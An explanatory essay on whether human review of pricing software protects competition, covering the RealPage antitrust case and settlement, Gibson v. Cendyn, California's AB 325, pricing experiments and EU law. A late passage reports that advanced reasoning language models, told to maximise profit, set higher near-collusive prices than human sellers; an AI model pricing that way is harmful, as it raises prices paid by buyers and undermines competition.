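RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. According to the amended complaint, published in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), RealPage estimated that it had at least 80 per cent of the US market for such software.

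The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains how the main products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, worked. They collected private data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others predicted whether current tenants would renew. The software used these predictions to estimate supply and demand at a building. It then recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments) before pricing individual units.

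Guardrails could change the model's price before anyone saw it. The department alleged that the software used competitors' rents to set a lower and an upper limit, never recommended less than the lower limit, but sometimes recommended more than the upper one. Suppose the limits for a one-bedroom apartment are $1,800 and $2,200. In a slow month, the model calculates that $1,700 would be best for the landlord, but the software recommends $1,800. In a busy month, the model calculates $2,300, and the software can recommend it. A property manager who reviews the $1,800 and takes off $20 has overridden the recommendation, but the tenant still pays $80 more than the price the model calculated.

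The manager could accept or reject the recommendation. A landlord could also turn on automatic acceptance, which put a recommended rent into effect without review if it met conditions such as a maximum increase. In its complaint, the Justice Department alleged that the software made recommendations easy to accept and "more difficult and time-consuming" to decline, and that RealPage pushed its clients to use automatic acceptance. RealPage also employed pricing advisers, who allegedly acted as a "check and balance" on property managers to get them to accept more recommendations. The screens in the small European hotels also made it easier to accept a price than to change it.

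### What the two sides made of it

The Justice Department alleged that landlords had agreed to share sensitive data and to use RealPage software they knew would align their rents. It argued that the software's recommendations were more than advice because RealPage monitored whether landlords followed them. It quoted a RealPage executive who said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". It also quoted the company's claim that its tool "helps curb" landlords' instinct to cut rents sharply in a weak market.

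The second quotation matters most for human oversight. A landlord who panics over empty apartments and cuts the rent may be making a costly mistake, much like Zara's managers when they cut prices to clear stock. But tenants benefit from a weak market through those cuts. Software that corrects the mistake can improve the landlord's pricing while leaving tenants worse off, even if it shares no private data.

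RealPage has maintained that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. When the company settled, its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said it helped operators make "informed, independent decisions", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. If that is right, frequent overrides are evidence of independence. On the government's account, they are much weaker evidence, because landlords were changing numbers that the software had already aligned. To settle the dispute, one would need to know what each landlord would have charged without the software, which the override rate does not show.

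No trial tested either account. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that it is not an admission by anyone, and Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, noted that the settlement included no financial penalty. The quotations come from a complaint, for which the government chose the most damaging ones.

### What the settlement changed

Under its settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede overrides, and it may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or its own staff for getting them to accept. Landlords must set their own conditions for automatic acceptance. A guardrail on daily changes must limit increases and decreases by the same percentage, which the landlord chooses. If a landlord lets recommendations go 5 per cent above the upper limit in the example, to $2,310, the software must also let them go 5 per cent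 below the lower limit, to $1,710.

Other terms stop the software from using competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage can still train its models on that data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from current leases.

The settlement's terms on data probably protect tenants more than the right to override does. A property manager who is completely free to reject a recommended rent will use that freedom for her employer's benefit, so tenants gain only when a lower rent also suits the landlord. The settlement also restricts RealPage but not the landlord's head office. It expressly lets landlords record why their managers rejected recommendations, which is good practice for measuring review but could also pressure managers who often charge less than recommended.

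Critics doubted that the settlement terms went far enough. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules for competitors, and how much competitor data landlords could still enter manually. The Justice Department stood by the settlement after receiving eight public comments, according to the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026).

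A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. It does not affect private lawsuits.

The landlords have been settling separately. The Justice Department's case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, lists proposed settlements with Cortland, Greystar and LivCor during 2025. LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved that deal in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In July, the Justice Department issued a *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on another landlord, Willow Bridge.

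### The Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued the software company Cendyn and several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels had licensed the same pricing software, and the guests claimed that this had raised room rates. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against the guests in August 2025.

By then, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained competition. The court disagreed, because the licences didn't limit how the hotels competed for guests. Each hotel remained free to set its own rates, and the software didn't pass one hotel's confidential information to another.

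The freedom to reject a price helped the hotels' case, but the ruling does not mean that an override button makes shared pricing software lawful. The judges did not have to decide how the law would apply if hotels had agreed with one another to use the software. The RealPage complaint alleged an agreement among competitors and the use of their private data, both of which were missing from the appeal.

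### Why a shared starting price can matter

Competitors can break US law by agreeing on a starting price, even if they later charge different amounts. In 1960, the Ninth Circuit ruled against an association of Plymouth car dealers in California whose members had agreed on list prices but still bargained with buyers. In 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission applied the same reasoning to software in a case about Atlantic City casino hotels. They argued that an agreement to start from an algorithm's prices can be illegal even if each hotel can depart from them.

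The research on advice gives an economic reason for the rule. Suppose two competing landlords would each charge $1,800 for an apartment without software. The software recommends $2,000 to both, and both managers think that is too high. One charges $1,880 (a weight of advice of 0.4) and the other $1,920 (0.6). Adherence is zero because neither manager accepts the recommendation, and the final rents differ, yet tenants pay $100 more on average. A manager may also hold out for a higher rent because she expects her competitor to have seen a similar recommendation.

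The $2,000 might reflect a real rise in demand that the managers had missed. In that case, rents would eventually have risen anyway, and the software only made them rise sooner. The starting price alone therefore doesn't prove harm, which is why US law also requires an agreement. Without an agreement, two landlords who follow the same adviser don't break the starting-price rule.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, to address shared pricing software. It covers any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitors' data to recommend, align, set or otherwise influence a price. Because the law covers recommendations, a company can't escape it by having a person approve each one. The law also applies to public data from competitors, whereas the RealPage settlement mainly restricts private data.

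Using such software isn't automatically illegal, but the statute prohibits using or distributing it as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. The statute doesn't define coercion, so the courts will have to decide whether it covers repeated calls from an adviser or a screen that makes overriding the recommendation tedious.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under the Cartwright Act. Plaintiffs must plausibly allege a conspiracy, but their complaint doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the companies. They still have to prove the conspiracy later. The change matters because outsiders can rarely tell, before seeing internal documents, whether a manager copied a price or arrived at it herself. AB 325 is a state law and doesn't change the federal ruling in *Gibson*.

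### When people undercut the algorithm

Researchers can compare prices with and without human control in laboratory markets, but not in the court cases. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, 300 people played sellers in two-seller markets. In each round, both sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper one, or split equally if the prices matched. No customer would pay more than 4. Each person played five games, and each game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round.

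The algorithm had learned to collude by playing against copies of itself. It began at 4, the price that maximized the two sellers' combined profit. If the other seller undercut it, it dropped to 1 and stayed there until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round. Then it returned to 4. A seller who undercut at 3 earned 180 in that round and 30 in the next, for a total of 210, whereas one who cooperated earned 120 in each round, for a total of 240.

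In the first group, people set their own prices. In the second, they could hand all their pricing to the algorithm at the start of a game. In the third, they could choose to see the algorithm's recommendations and override them in any round.

| Group | Average share who chose the algorithm | Average market price in the last game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm available | – | 3.12 |
| Full delegation available | 53% | 2.72 |
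| Recommendations with overrides available | 82% | 2.22 |

As in Dietvorst's experiments, people were more willing to use an algorithm they could overrule. More surprisingly, an algorithm designed to keep prices high ended up lowering them. Full delegation did raise prices in the first game, to about 3.16 from 2.52 without an algorithm. But over the five games, only people without access to an algorithm learned to cooperate.

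Whenever both sellers delegated fully, the price stayed at 4 and each earned 120 a round. When both used recommendations they could override, the price averaged about 2.5 and each earned 69. The right to override therefore benefited customers at the sellers' expense.

When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, some sellers charged less, but they weren't trying to help customers. When it recommended 1, as a punishment, between 32 and 43 per cent charged more, depending on the game. This prolonged the punishment, because the algorithm kept recommending 1 until both sellers had charged it. In one case, it recommended 1 for 21 rounds in a row.

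Under full delegation, people who had kept control of their own prices caused the trouble. In about a third of the markets with one algorithm and one person, the person undercut the algorithm, charged 1 to end the algorithm's punishment, and then undercut it again. Someone who did this perfectly would earn an average of 105 a round instead of 120, but would leave the other seller with only 15. The researchers think these people cared more about beating the other seller than about their own earnings. Confusion is a less likely explanation because the participants had practised against the algorithm beforehand.

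Real managers may behave differently. A landlord's employee has a boss who can see that undercutting costs money, and the experiment had no vendor to pressure people who rejected recommendations. The market was also simple, with two sellers of identical goods. Still, the results show that one can't infer what prices people will charge from how an algorithm behaves against itself.

### When people write the rules

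Many online sellers don't approve individual prices. They choose rules, such as "undercut the cheapest rival by one", and let software apply them. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the design of the dashboard affects the rules people choose. The 966 online participants played five games in fixed pairs. In each game, each seller picked a starting price from 2 to 10 and set rules for what to do after winning or losing the sale. The rules then ran for 50 periods, during which nobody could intervene.

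In each period, one buyer bought one item from the cheaper seller, so every price increase was a direct transfer from the buyer to the sellers. The price would be 2 under full competition and 10 under perfect cooperation between sellers.

Some dashboards carried a message that warned against price wars and encouraged long-term profit, as commercial tools do. Others added a chatbot, a menu of three ready-made strategies, or a button for a single strategy, tit-for-tat, with the suggestion that both sellers use it and start at 10. The researchers also ran the rules that people wrote for the first game against those of sellers who had seen only the plain dashboard.

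| Dashboard | Average price | Average price against sellers with the plain dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.43 | 3.23 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 3.18 |
| Price-war warning | 4.13 | 3.56 |
| Warning and chatbot | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Warning and menu | 4.26 | 3.53 |
| Warning and tit-for-tat button | 5.28 | 3.86 |

Participants kept full control, and every possible rule was available on every dashboard. A short warning still raised prices by about 20 per cent, and the tit-for-tat button raised them by more than half. The second column suggests that part of the increase would remain even if a competitor used a different tool. But the button's effect was only about a third as large against sellers with the plain dashboard, so much of it probably depended on both sellers seeing the same suggestion.

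Starting prices seem to explain most of the differences. Once the researchers accounted for them, none of the dashboards had a clear effect. This fits the legal concern about shared starting prices. However, sellers here chose their own starting prices, and those who wanted to cooperate may have chosen both a high starting price and gentler rules.

Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that human control was the means by which a software provider could raise prices, rather than a safeguard against it. They also doubt that symmetrical guardrails, like those in the RealPage settlement, are enough. Most of their dashboards led to higher prices, even though none used a fixed rule that pushed prices in only one direction.

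They then gave the plain dashboard to language models and told them to maximise their own profit. Llama 3.3, from 2024, charged less than people. More advanced models, from early 2026, charged more, especially when they could reason at length before answering. GLM-5 with reasoning switched on reached higher prices than any human group. When the pairings included different kinds of reasoning models, the average was 5.20, about the same as for people with the tit-for-tat button. That figure comes from only 15 pairs, and newer models may behave differently.

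Whether human control lowered prices therefore depended on what people controlled and what the provider told them. People who could react in every round undercut a collusive algorithm and brought prices down. People who wrote rules in advance on a plain dashboard charged less than the reasoning models. But once the provider suggested a cooperative strategy and made it easy to choose, people charged about as much as those models did. Neither experiment included landlords' private data, thousands of products or a manager whose salary was at stake.

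### What European law asks of the reviewer

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

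Awareness is a modest requirement, since the students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions even after a warning. The article also sets human oversight the goal of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not to competition. A reviewer could fully meet the requirement and still approve a price that two rivals' software had pushed up.

Most pricing software falls outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, as well as systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which can affect the interest rate on a loan. The list doesn't include setting hotel rates, supermarket prices, clearance prices or ordinary apartment rents.

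The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including insurance and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The later date matters little for pricing.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then ask for human intervention and contest the result.

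A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

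The Las Vegas ruling gave weight to the hotels' freedom to reject a price, whereas the European court looked at how much the score influenced what the bank did. The two cases concern different laws and different harms, so they don't conflict. But under the European approach, very high adherence to an algorithm's output can count against a company that claims a person made the decision. The court didn't say how high adherence would have to be.

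For pricing, Article 22 matters mainly when a company uses personal data to set a price for one person. Charging everyone €140 for a room isn't a decision about a particular guest. European data protection authorities have said that personalised prices could affect someone significantly enough for Article 22 if they are so high that they effectively shut that person out of a product or service. A high insurance premium could easily do this, but a slightly more expensive hotel room probably wouldn't.

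### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice, override good advice and struggle to tell one from the other. So the policies, in his view, give a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed systems and lets both agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person overseeing the algorithm.

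Green's argument about governments also applies to pricing. A landlord accused of following a shared algorithm can point to the override button, and the software company can say that the landlord made the decision. The property manager, who may have had only a few seconds to review each rent and no way to see the guardrails behind it, ends up responsible for a system she didn't design.

Imperfect review can make results worse than no review, and a company that believes its reviewers will catch mistakes may take less care over the software. Still, Green's evidence counts against untested review, not against human review in general. The emergency doctors had information that the risk score lacked, and the better half of Zalando's overrides raised profit. Well-chosen reviewers can help, and a company can test whether they do.

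Green's proposal would move the burden of proof from critics to the organisation that wants to use the software. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system.

Human overseers need authority to protect competition and consumers, but authority isn't enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. The last condition is the hardest to meet in pricing. A property manager might have the power to lower a rent and know that it is too high for the neighbourhood, but her job is to earn money for the landlord. Training her to resist automation bias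 would make her better at that job, which could mean higher rents.

That is why someone outside the company has to check for harm to competition. Under the settlement, a monitor will oversee RealPage for three years, and the Justice Department can inspect the software's code and interview employees. RealPage's chief lawyer must also certify the company's compliance every year. A monitor who reads the code can find a lower limit that the software never overrides, which a property manager could not detect from a recommended rent of $1,800.

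A landlord with 200 buildings could test whether human review protects tenants by hiding the software's rent recommendations from managers at 50 of them, chosen at random, and comparing rents after a year. If those managers charged less for similar apartments, the other managers' right to override the software would not have been enough to undo its influence. The test would probably understate the software's effect, because the 50 buildings would still compete with others that used it. Companies' own experiments don't test this, and no landlord has much reason to do so voluntarily, so a regulator or a court would have to require it.
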